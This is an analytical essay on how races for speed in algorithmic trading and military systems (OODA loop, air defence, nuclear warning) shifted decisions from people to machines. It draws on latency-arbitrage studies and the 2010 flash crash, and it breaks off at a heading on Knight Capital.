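# Speed Competition in Algorithmic Trading and Military Decisions as a Precedent for Delegating Judgment to AI

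## How can competition for speed take decisions away from people?

In financial trading, air defence and nuclear warning, rivals have competed to act faster than one another, which has shortened the time for decisions. On stock exchanges, computers respond to price changes within millionths of a second. Warships carry guns that can pick out an incoming missile and fire at it without a new order. An American or Russian president would have minutes to decide how to respond if sensors indicated a nuclear attack. In all three fields, people handed some decisions to machines or to rules fixed in advance, and kept others for themselves. Military planners and researchers now look to this history for hints of what will happen as armed forces and companies delegate decisions to artificial intelligence. Concern about such delegation predates today's AI; Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human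 Decisionmaking* appeared in the US Army War College's journal in 2001.

Competition to reduce latency, the delay between an event and a system's response to it, tends to lead to delegation because a person is usually the slowest part of the chain from sensor to action. Delegation means giving a machine, or a rule fixed in advance, the authority to act without a new human decision.

### Why being first pays

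Trading shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.01. The firm wants to cancel its offer, and its rivals want to buy before it can. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so whoever gets there first keeps the penny, however small the gap. Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price by trading on it before the firm that posted it can cancel. It is one form of high-frequency trading, which is automated trading whose profit depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes how firms competing for speed even place their computers in the same data centre as the exchange's.

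Military officers usually explain the value of speed through John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who spent his retirement giving briefings on how wars are won. Boyd described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the "OODA loop". For example, a pilot sees where the enemy aircraft is, interprets what he sees using his training, experience and culture (orienting), chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out, and looks again.

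The opponent is running the same cycle. If the first pilot completes a turn while the second is still working out how to answer the previous one, the second pilot's answer fits a situation that no longer exists, and he must observe, orient and decide again. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, makes the same point about military operations in general. After a few repetitions, the slower side is acting on an increasingly outdated picture. The slides in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published posthumously, pair the aim of compressing one's own time with that of stretching out the adversary's. A side can therefore gain by obscuring its rival's view as well as by acting faster. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) summarizes the idea as changing the situation "faster than other side can figure you out", and then changing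 it again.

Boyd's cycle explains well how speed can bring success in war, but his examples are rather weak evidence that it usually does. He opens with the German offensive of 1940, the duels between American and Soviet-built jets over Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976, all successes that he picked because they fit. The slides that Richards reproduces also list fast armoured offensives that failed, including the German ones in Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and in the Ardennes in 1944–45.

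People who cite Boyd for the view that faster always wins also leave out two parts of his thinking. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, writes that rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Boyd's final drawing of the cycle also contains a shortcut, labelled "implicit guidance and control", that leads from orientation to action without an explicit decision. A trained pilot who breaks hard away from a missile does not stop to choose, but relies on judgment formed in training. People were thus acting without a fresh decision long before they gave the job to machines.

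### How much time there is

The table compares the time available in each field with the time a person needs. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button at an expected signal. It takes minutes at least to deliberate, which means weighing doubtful evidence, asking a colleague and considering what happens if one is wrong.

| Setting | Time available | Can a person react? | Can a person deliberate? |
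|---|---|---|---|
| Latency-arbitrage race (most common length) | 5–10 millionths of a second | No: 25,000 to 50,000 times too slow | No |
| Sea-skimming missile approaching a ship | Roughly 40–90 seconds | Yes | No |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | Minutes | Yes | Only in a shortened form |

The trading figure comes from *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), which used message records for London-traded shares. The records include failed messages as well as successful ones, so they show who lost each race. The missile figure is calculated from the curve of the earth, which hides a missile flying 5 metres above the water from a radar at 20 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds; at 700 metres per second it takes 40. The crew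 has less time than this to decide, because they must also detect and identify the missile and leave time for the interceptor to fly. On nuclear warning, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that decision makers "have minutes".

These limits have different origins, which affects how far the pressure for speed can go. In trading, the fastest rival sets the limit, so no reaction time stays good enough for long. On the ship, the missile sets it. A defence that reacts in two seconds does better than one that reacts in ten, perhaps because it gets a second shot, but at some point extra speed helps very little until somebody builds a faster missile. The nuclear limit depends partly on policy. A leader who plans to launch on warning has to fire after sensors report an attack and before the warheads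 land. The time pressure is much less if the leader is prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate later.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop when the machine proceeds unless they veto the action, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time.

The Pentagon uses different categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and "on the loop" with its "operator-supervised" ones. But the Pentagon definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because once activated they can select and attack targets without further input. A weapon the Pentagon calls autonomous may therefore still have a person watching it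 who can stop it.

Whether a supervisor is on or out of the loop also depends on how much time they have to intervene. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that attack "without any human input or interaction". A supervisor with a stop button and a tenth of a second to use it is still on the loop by that definition, but out of it by the test used here. This test is more useful for studying speed because it shows how a person can go from on the loop to out of it with the same equipment, if targets come faster or in greater numbers.

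A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine how much control a person has over it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice still had to decide on each attack. The drone was apparently capable of more autonomy than its users allowed.

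Some specialists would like to drop the term "in the loop" altogether. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, takes the case of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch it, but the missile then steers itself to the target, so a person is in the loop for the first decision and out of it for the second. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, goes further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argues that loop language suggests a constant supervision that even ordinary guided weapons never had. He points out that the directive required "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, not a human in the loop. That wording may not last. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon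 memo of January 2026 had apparently removed the requirement, and the White House later ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

Horowitz is right about the confusion, but the terms are still useful if one specifies which decision they describe, such as launching the missile or choosing its target.

### Three ways to lose judgment

Competition for speed takes decisions away from people most plainly when a machine acts alone and nobody claims that a person makes the final choice. No trader can see the individual race in which a computer buys a share at an outdated price. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be called back.

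People can also lose control of a decision when they keep a veto but lack the time or information to use it. This loss is less visible because the organisation chart still shows a person in charge. The operator of an air-defence battery may have seconds to overrule a system that has labelled an aircraft hostile, and may know nothing about the aircraft except what that system displays. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, makes the operator even less likely to refuse. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft with crews at their consoles. Rules can help operators get better information. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive that Horowitz's office rewrote, calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand and that give them transparent feedback,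 but such displays don't give operators more time to decide.

A 2026 essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, questions the common assumption that people and machines together outperform either alone. It argues that placing people inside a system that runs at machine speed makes the system worse, because they must make fast, complex decisions in conditions that suit people badly. Even if that is right, the remedy could be either to remove people from the system or to slow it down.

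Finally, people can make the judgment earlier, when they write the rules. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can follow. Horowitz considers this a use of human judgment, because a commander authorised the gun's use and an operator chose to switch modes. A trading firm that caps how much its program may lose in a day also makes a decision, but does so before the program trades.

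People who decide in advance how a machine will act still exercise judgment, only earlier, so the removal of human judgment is a matter of degree. Deciding in advance also overlaps with letting the machine act alone, since every such machine follows rules or training that came from people. But if any earlier human decision counted as enough, approving the machine's purchase would excuse anything it did. The degree of human judgment seems to depend on how close the decision was to the event, how much the person who made it knew about the circumstances, and whether anyone can still revoke it. An operator who switches on a gun when missiles are already inbound, and who can see what else is in the sky, keeps much of the decision, and more than a programmer who wrote a targeting rule three years earlier.

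Handing a decision from a person to a program also loses some judgment, because a rule has to spell out what a person could be left to work out. Scharre's example is the order to defend yourself but not start a war. A soldier can more or less follow it, but a programmer has to decide beforehand what counts as starting a war. People can still be held responsible when this judgment is lost. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, and also that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

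### The claim under test

Some argue that rivals' speed pushes people out of decisions even when they know the risks. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2016, which Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* reproduces. Work asked "how would we respond?" if competitors turn to "Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. Scharre calls the danger an arms race in speed and fears it could end in a flash war, an escalation between automated forces too fast for people to stop. The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

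Knowing the risk might not stop rivals from delegating decisions to machines. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to delegate a decision. Let *v* be what the faster side gains and the slower side loses, and let *r* be each side's expected loss from its own machine's mistakes. A side that delegates alone gets *v* − *r*, while its rival gets −*v*. If both delegate, the advantage cancels and each gets −*r*. If neither does, each gets 0. Whenever *v* exceeds *r*, delegating is the better choice whatever the other side does, since *v* − *r* is greater than 0 and −*r* is greater than −*v*. Both therefore delegate, even if they know *r* exactly, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

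The same calculation shows when the claim could fail. If the mistakes are serious enough, *r* exceeds *v* and each side does better to keep people making the decisions. Anything that protects the slower side reduces *v*. One example is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to answer it later, such as those on submarines at sea. A rule that binds both sides can remove the option to delegate. And if the machine makes better decisions than the person, *r* is negative, and each side would delegate even without competition.

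The belief that rivals will be less constrained could start a race for speed whether or not it is true. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in 2016, said that others were "going to do it" and would be less constrained. A decade later, Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reported that American commanders insisted AI would support decisions to strike, not control them. A caption beside that report asserted that China and Russia had no such qualms.

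Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim:

- People kept a decision for years although a faster automatic option existed and a rival had it or was building it, and they did not lose by waiting.
- People left the decision for some other reason. Scharre gives two motives for taking the human out of a weapon, speed and loss of communications. A drone that must find its own target because the enemy has jammed its radio link says little about speed. Savings on staff, or better accuracy, would be rival explanations too.
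- Knowledge of the danger led to rules or equipment that gave people their time back, and competitors accepted them.
- The people involved did not know the risks when they delegated. That would leave the word "even" in the claim untested, and would suggest that warnings might have worked.

A weaker claim is that speed creates pressure which people can resist with some difficulty. Scharre seems to hold something close to it. He expects strong competitive pressure to take people out of the loop in certain situations, but he also says that militaries have choices about how they use the technology. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, called the speed that AI could bring to command "very compelling", but a year later he said that he favoured keeping people in the decision to use lethal force. A case in which people resisted the pressure, but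 only with effort and expense, would refute the strong claim and support the weak one.

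## Why did trading firms keep paying for speed?

By 2005, trading firms were using computers to compete for price differences between Chicago and New York that typically lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for a person to press a button. Computers were therefore already making the decisions in these trades, but the firms kept spending to save thousandths of a second, then millionths, and now billionths. The later spending took no further decisions away from people, so it needs a separate explanation.

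### How a quote goes stale

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of the current offers to buy and sell each stock. A trader posts an offer with a price and a quantity, and it stays on the list until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. If an incoming order could match several offers, the exchange fills it from the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, from the oldest.

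A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell a share at the same time. It might offer to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01, and it earns the 2p difference, called the spread, whenever one customer sells to it and another buys from it. Investors pay the spread to trade immediately. High-frequency firms had taken over this business on most trading venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

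When news makes one of these quotes stale, rivals try to trade at the old price before the market maker can cancel it. This is called latency arbitrage, or "sniping" among traders.

Market makers in older economic models lose money to traders with private information. In a speed race, everyone sees the same public news at the same moment, but someone still profits because the exchange processes messages one at a time and has to put one first.

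### Five equally fast firms

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) models this race. To illustrate, suppose one firm quotes 5,000 shares and four others watch. News moves the share's value 2p past the quote, which puts £100 at stake. All five firms get the news at the same instant and have equally fast equipment, so the order of their messages depends on luck.

Whenever such news arrives, the quoting firm has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses £100, so its average loss is £80. Each of the four snipers gains £20 on average.

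A firm will quote on these terms only if it does at least as well as it would by sniping. A sniper makes £20 from every such piece of news, while the quoting firm loses £80, so the quoting firm has to earn £100 from ordinary customers to match the sniper. Customers therefore fund the whole prize through a wider spread, and the five firms share it equally.

Now suppose equipment that halves a firm's latency costs £5 per piece of news. The table shows a firm's average income after that cost, whether it quotes or snipes, assuming the spread doesn't change.

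| | The other four don't upgrade | The other four upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| The firm upgrades | £95 | £15 |
| The firm doesn't upgrade | £20 | £0 |

Each firm is better off upgrading, whatever the others do. But once all five have upgraded, their messages reach the exchange sooner, in an order that still depends on luck. The quoting firm still wins one race in five, and each firm has £15 instead of £20. When a faster machine goes on sale, the firms face the same choice again. Upgrading stops being worthwhile only when each firm's equipment costs £20 per piece of news, and by then the five have spent the entire £100 that customers paid.

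The model traps firms that want to win races, but a market maker can decline to race and stay in business. A firm with slow equipment can keep quoting at the same spread. It loses every race, at £100 a time, but it collects £100 from its customers and has no fast equipment to pay for. It breaks even, as the fast firms do once they have paid for their equipment. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* proved that fast and slow firms can both supply quotes in this way.

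### Chicago and New York

Cramton and colleagues tested the idea on a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices should move together, so when one jumps, quotes for the other are briefly stale.

The median opportunity to profit from such a gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 of an index point, or $4 on a futures contract worth $50 a point, though it should have fallen if competition had been reducing the prize. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary for the Richmond Fed, also highlights that opportunities became shorter while profit stayed constant. This fits the five-firm example, because faster machines change how quickly somebody takes the money but not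 how much there is to take. Cramton and colleagues estimate the prize for this one pair of products at roughly $75 million a year.

A prize of that size helps explain why a telecom company, Spread Networks, built a new cable between Chicago and New York, which it announced it had completed in June 2010. The company reportedly spent $300 million on an 825-mile route through the Allegheny Mountains to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13 (Chicago Booth Review, 2013), saving 1.5 milliseconds each way. A firm using the old route would have lost every race to an otherwise equally fast firm using the new one.

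The advantage was fragile because radio signals travel faster than light in a cable. Light moves through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so the cable's round trip of 13 milliseconds was already close to the minimum for its length. A radio signal can make the same trip in about 9 milliseconds. Firms moved on to chains of microwave towers, and by 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between financial centres on different continents.

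*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) found the same acceleration in a newer market, cryptocurrency exchanges, where it followed arbitrage trades that take two steps to complete. On Binance, one of these exchanges, the largest share of the volume in one common type of trade moved from sequences with 70–80 milliseconds between the steps to sequences with less than 10, but the profit per sequence fell. Competition may therefore reduce profits in some markets after all, although the study inferred competition from the lower profits and faster trades rather than measuring it directly. For the older pair of products, Manahov, in *The implications of extraordinary speed in contemporary financial markets trading*, found that high-frequency traders still made significant profits after transaction costs, and that they cancelled many orders within 20 milliseconds of sending them.

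### What the losers' messages reveal

Researchers can infer little about the whole market from one pair of products. For years nobody could measure the rest, because public trading records contain only events that change the order book. If four firms try to snipe a quote and one succeeds, the exchange sends each loser a message, but the public record shows only the trade. It omits the three failed orders and the market maker's late cancellation.

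Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to get those messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. A device at the outer edge of the exchange's network had timed each message on arrival. This is the right place to judge a race because a firm's own equipment makes no difference beyond that point.

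Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race if at least two participants acted on the same share at nearly the same time, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The participants could all be snipers, or they could be snipers and a market maker trying to cancel its quote.

For the hundred largest companies, the study found an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, or about one a minute. The usual winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so small that in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived slightly after the losing one and won because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races made up 22% of trading volume.

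These figures depend on what counts as "nearly the same time". With a window of up to 3 milliseconds, the share of volume in races rises to 44%.

The average race was worth about £2, and a race at the 90th percentile only about £7. In one race in five, the winner was losing money a second later. But six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them (a race can have several losers). These six did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing quotes in races, but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were hit. Much of the money therefore went from slower market makers to a few fast firms, though the slower firms remained in the market, as the model allows.

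Being fast did not protect a firm when others raced to trade against its quotes. Market makers, including the fastest, lost money on quotes traded in these races and made a modest profit on the rest. This is perhaps the best direct evidence for the one-in-five arithmetic.

The concentration fits the model less well, because five identical firms would share the prize and spend it all on equipment, while a few leaders with a lasting edge can keep some of it. Baron and colleagues (2019) found in Swedish data that the relatively faster high-frequency firms earned significantly greater profits. Some firms probably kept paying for speed because their lead made them money, and others because they would have lost their share of the races by stopping.

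### What the races cost investors

To work out the cost, Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the volume traded outside them and got 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Dividing by all trading volume gives 0.42. Investors in these shares paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points. Without the races, market makers wouldn't have to recover the 0.53, and trading would cost about 17% less.

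A charge of 0.53 basis points comes to 53p on a £10,000 purchase, or £530,000 a year for a pension fund that trades £10 billion of shares annually. Michael Lewis, author of the high-frequency trading bestseller *Flash Boys* (2014), had called the market "rigged", while the head of an industry lobby group had called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues thought both were partly right. Ordinary households need not worry about the charge, but large investors pay noticeably more and a small number of firms collect the proceeds.

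The total for Britain was about £60 million a year. The estimate for the world's share markets was around $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race could last. The global figure is much less certain, because it extends a relationship found in nine weeks of London trading to exchanges with different rules and firms. It also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where the same races occur.

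That figure may now be too low even for shares. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) puts American share trading in 2025 at about $1.1 trillion a day, roughly half of it on exchanges. At London's rate of 0.42 basis points, the on-exchange half alone would yield nearly $6 billion a year. This is a rough estimate, because London's 2015 rate may not apply in America ten years later.

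Whatever part of the $5 billion prize a fast firm keeps as profit is a transfer, not a loss to society. The waste is what firms spend on cables, towers, chips and engineers whose only use is to be faster than rivals. In the model, firms spend the whole prize this way, but with six firms in the lead, the waste could be much smaller.

### Down to billionths of a second

More recent measurements show that the race continued, though several rely on public feeds and so again omit the losers. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed more than a year of trading in a Chicago futures contract on the Nasdaq-100 share index. The exchange often completed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond (a millionth of a second) apart, but it published at most one packet of data about every 7.5 microseconds. Orders that close together can't be replies to one another, because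 nobody outside the exchange has seen the first, but they could be several firms' replies to the same earlier event. Maciejewski found traffic that looked like a race after trades, but left open why the orders arrived so close together.

The firms' own decisions account for very little of the remaining delay. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that the gap between events on an exchange was most often around 29 microseconds. Nearly all of that is the time a message takes to cross the network, pass through the exchange and come back, while the trading program's decision takes a few microseconds.

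Trading firms on the futures exchange Eurex now compete over differences of less than a microsecond. *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), published by Eurex's owner, Deutsche Börse, gives 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) as the shortest reaction time the exchange's equipment allows between sending out market data and receiving an order in reply. For the most active products, about ten firms were reacting in under 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of that limit. Light travels about 13 metres in 43 nanoseconds, and the exchange trims its customers' cables so that their lengths differ by no more than 35 centimetres.

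With so little time left to save, some firms start sending an order before they know whether they want it, which traders call speculative triggering. A packet of market data arrives bit by bit. The first bits show only that something is coming, later ones show what kind of event it is, and the price and quantity can arrive as late as 100 nanoseconds after the start. The network switches reserve a place in the queue for whichever message begins first. A firm can therefore begin its order at the first bit, read the rest of the packet while the order is leaving, and then either complete the order or spoil it.

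In 2020 Eurex gave firms a separate address for orders they had started to send and then decided against, to keep them from burdening the trading system. The number of packets sent there has risen ever since. Competition has thus reduced the time machines have to decide, long after it left people with no time to do so.

A dispute over this practice suggests what a few nanoseconds are worth. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleged that rivals were streaming millions of malformed packets so that the first part of an order was always on its way. According to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this gained up to 6.4 nanoseconds, enough to quadruple the chance of being first. Mosaic estimated that the practice cost other participants up to €100 million.

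Eurex maintained that the practice complied with its rules and that the packets never reached the trading system. A German court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance. Eurex then announced that every packet would count toward its traffic limits from 20 April 2026. Market participants said this amounted to a ban, which Eurex denied.

Mosaic's figures come from an aggrieved competitor, but they match what the model predicts for a firm that falls slightly behind in a business that consists of winning races. Mosaic said the practice had driven it to the brink of insolvency, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*.

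### What automation gave investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading rightly reply that investors trade far more cheaply than they did when people on trading floors set the prices. The best-known evidence comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing its quotes automatically in 2003, starting with some shares and adding others over several months. Because this made algorithmic trading easier in some shares before others, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) could separate the effect of the algorithms from everything else that was changing. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, chiefly for large companies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that quotes also became more informative.

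A computer is a cheaper market maker than a person because it can track thousands of shares at once, with no trader's salary to pay for each. It can also withdraw a quote soon after news arrives, so it needs a smaller margin to cover losses from trading at outdated prices. If automation brought that saving, a charge of half a basis point seems a modest price for it.

But investors could have had most of the saving in trading costs without the charge imposed by the speed race. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell mainly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds. This timing isn't conclusive, because spreads in the most heavily traded shares may by then have been so close to the smallest allowed price step that they could barely fall further. A better argument is that a market maker gains from being faster than the people and slower machines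 that might trade against its outdated prices, but gains nothing when all its rivals speed up equally. Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for instance every tenth of a second, which would keep computerized trading but remove the reward for being a microsecond ahead.

Trading is weak evidence that rivals' speed alone pushes people out of decisions. Firms had a strong reason to replace human market makers with programs even without a race, because the programs did the everyday work better and at lower cost. Competition for speed hastened the change and made it hard to reverse. The spending since then is much better evidence for a narrower point, that firms will keep buying speed even when they gain nothing from it as a group. Average spreads and race profits are also a poor guide to the damage from rare failures, in which many programs go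 wrong before anyone can intervene.

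## What happened in the flash crashes, and could anyone have stepped in?

The best-known flash crash happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies dropped by almost 1,000 points, then regained most of the loss before the close. Two later failures each began with a mistake at one firm, the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in London in 2022. In all three cases, programs made the individual trades faster than anyone could follow, but somebody usually had minutes to notice that something was wrong, and at Knight more than an hour.

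### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, completed a joint report in September 2010. The times and figures below come from an edited version of the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). All times are New York time.

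The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index that trades in Chicago. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and between the early morning and 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-mini shrank from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. A large seller could therefore move the price much further than it could have that morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. The regulators didn't name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The firm said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

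The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The group could instead have asked a broker to arrange the sale, entered the orders by hand, or used a program that took account of price and time. For an earlier sale of at least this size, it had combined manual trading with programs of that kind, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

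The 9% rule used high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. If 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But if half of that volume came from fast firms trading the same contracts among themselves, 4,500 of those sales would have no new buyer. The extra selling would add to the volume, and the program would sell even faster.

High-frequency traders seem to have bought many of the early contracts, and by about 2:41 p.m. they had bought some 3,300 more than they had sold. They rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000, competing with the fund group's program for the same buyers. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

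Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders accounted for nearly half of all trading, over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price soon began to climb. The fund group's program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so more than half of its order went through during the recovery. It was still selling without regard to price, but its sales no longer pushed the market down once there were enough buyers.

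### What people did when the programs stopped

The trouble spread to individual stocks at about 2:45, just as the futures were starting to recover. Many market makers had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that traders could assess the situation before continuing. The pauses worked as intended, and traders took over from the systems.

They then had to decide, within minutes, whether the prices on their screens were real. They also had to consider whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm with purchases and no matching sales. Several firms told the regulators that they feared some cataclysm they hadn't heard about. Some offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others traded by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded.

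Sell orders kept arriving, many from small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price falls to a chosen level. With the normal buyers gone, some of these orders met "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers post only because they must always quote something. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close.

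These were extreme cases. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the CFTC and SEC published that May, found that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. About 70% of those that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a share.

People did step in on 6 May. Traders checked their data and returned, which brought most prices back to normal by about 3:00. Each firm that withdrew had a good reason to, given how little it knew, but together the firms removed the buyers that the market needed and took about a quarter of an hour to return.

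### Four explanations

Economists and prosecutors have since offered explanations that compete with the regulators' or add to it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the behavior of fast traders in the E-mini. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the fund group's trades and argued that the link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken. In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by posting orders one intends to cancel.

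| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC, 2010 | A huge sale, by a program that took no account of price, in a market short of buyers | Trading records and interviews with firms |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | More selling than fast traders would absorb | Every E-mini trade over four days, by account |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | A break in the trading that keeps related prices in line | The large seller's trades, and prices in both markets |
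| The case against Sarao | False sell orders that made supply look larger | Records of his orders, and his guilty plea to spoofing |

The trading data support the regulators' explanation. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, more than the difference. Without those sales the market might have balanced, although some of the buyers probably came only because the price had fallen. But the preliminary report noted that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. The sale seems to have done so much damage only because it was unusually fast and the market was nervous. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, likewise concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

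Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts in every trade. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour over the three days before the crash, then examined what those accounts did on the day of the crash. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the relationship between their buying and the price was the same as on the earlier days. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%. So the crash didn't require any fast trader's program to malfunction or do anything new. These traders routinely sold quickly to keep their holdings small, which was harmless on a calm day, but on 6 May there were too few buyers for what they were selling.

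People often cite this work for the view that fast traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. The second claim is plausible but less certain. The price fell further when fast traders sold their 2,000 contracts, and by 2:45:28 offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, so even a modest sale could lower the price. But the study doesn't infer causation from the way holdings and prices moved together, because each affects the other. It also doesn't independently support the regulators' account, because they based part of that account on an early version of the study.

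The argument from broken links concerns arbitrageurs, traders who buy a product where it is cheap and sell a near-equivalent where it is expensive. When futures are under selling pressure, they normally buy E-minis and sell shares or index funds, which spreads the selling to other markets. If they stop, the futures price has to fall further. But arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling other index products during the steepest part of the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that a group of accounts which probably included these firms took on most of the 30,000-contract gap. And by 2:45:28 the main index fund had few buyers left to absorb selling, with buy orders equivalent to about 1,200 E-mini contracts. A broken link could well have deepened the fall, but it seems unlikely to have been the original cause.

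The case against Sarao depends on records of unfilled orders, which Kirilenko and colleagues did not have. Their data covered only completed trades, and a spoofer intends to cancel his orders before they trade. According to the American government, Sarao's program kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours on 6 May, moving them whenever the price came close. At times they were worth nearly $200 million and made up a fifth or more of all visible sell orders. The preliminary report had found far more orders to sell than to buy between 2:30 and 2:45, and some of the sell orders may have been his.

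He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but prosecutors didn't have to prove that he caused the crash. By the government's timeline, he switched the program off about a minute before the steepest fall began. He had also used such methods on many other days without a crash. The false orders may have discouraged some buyers beforehand and so helped make the market fragile. But the fund group's sale, which was real and about twenty times larger, remains the better explanation of why the market crashed at that moment.

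### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

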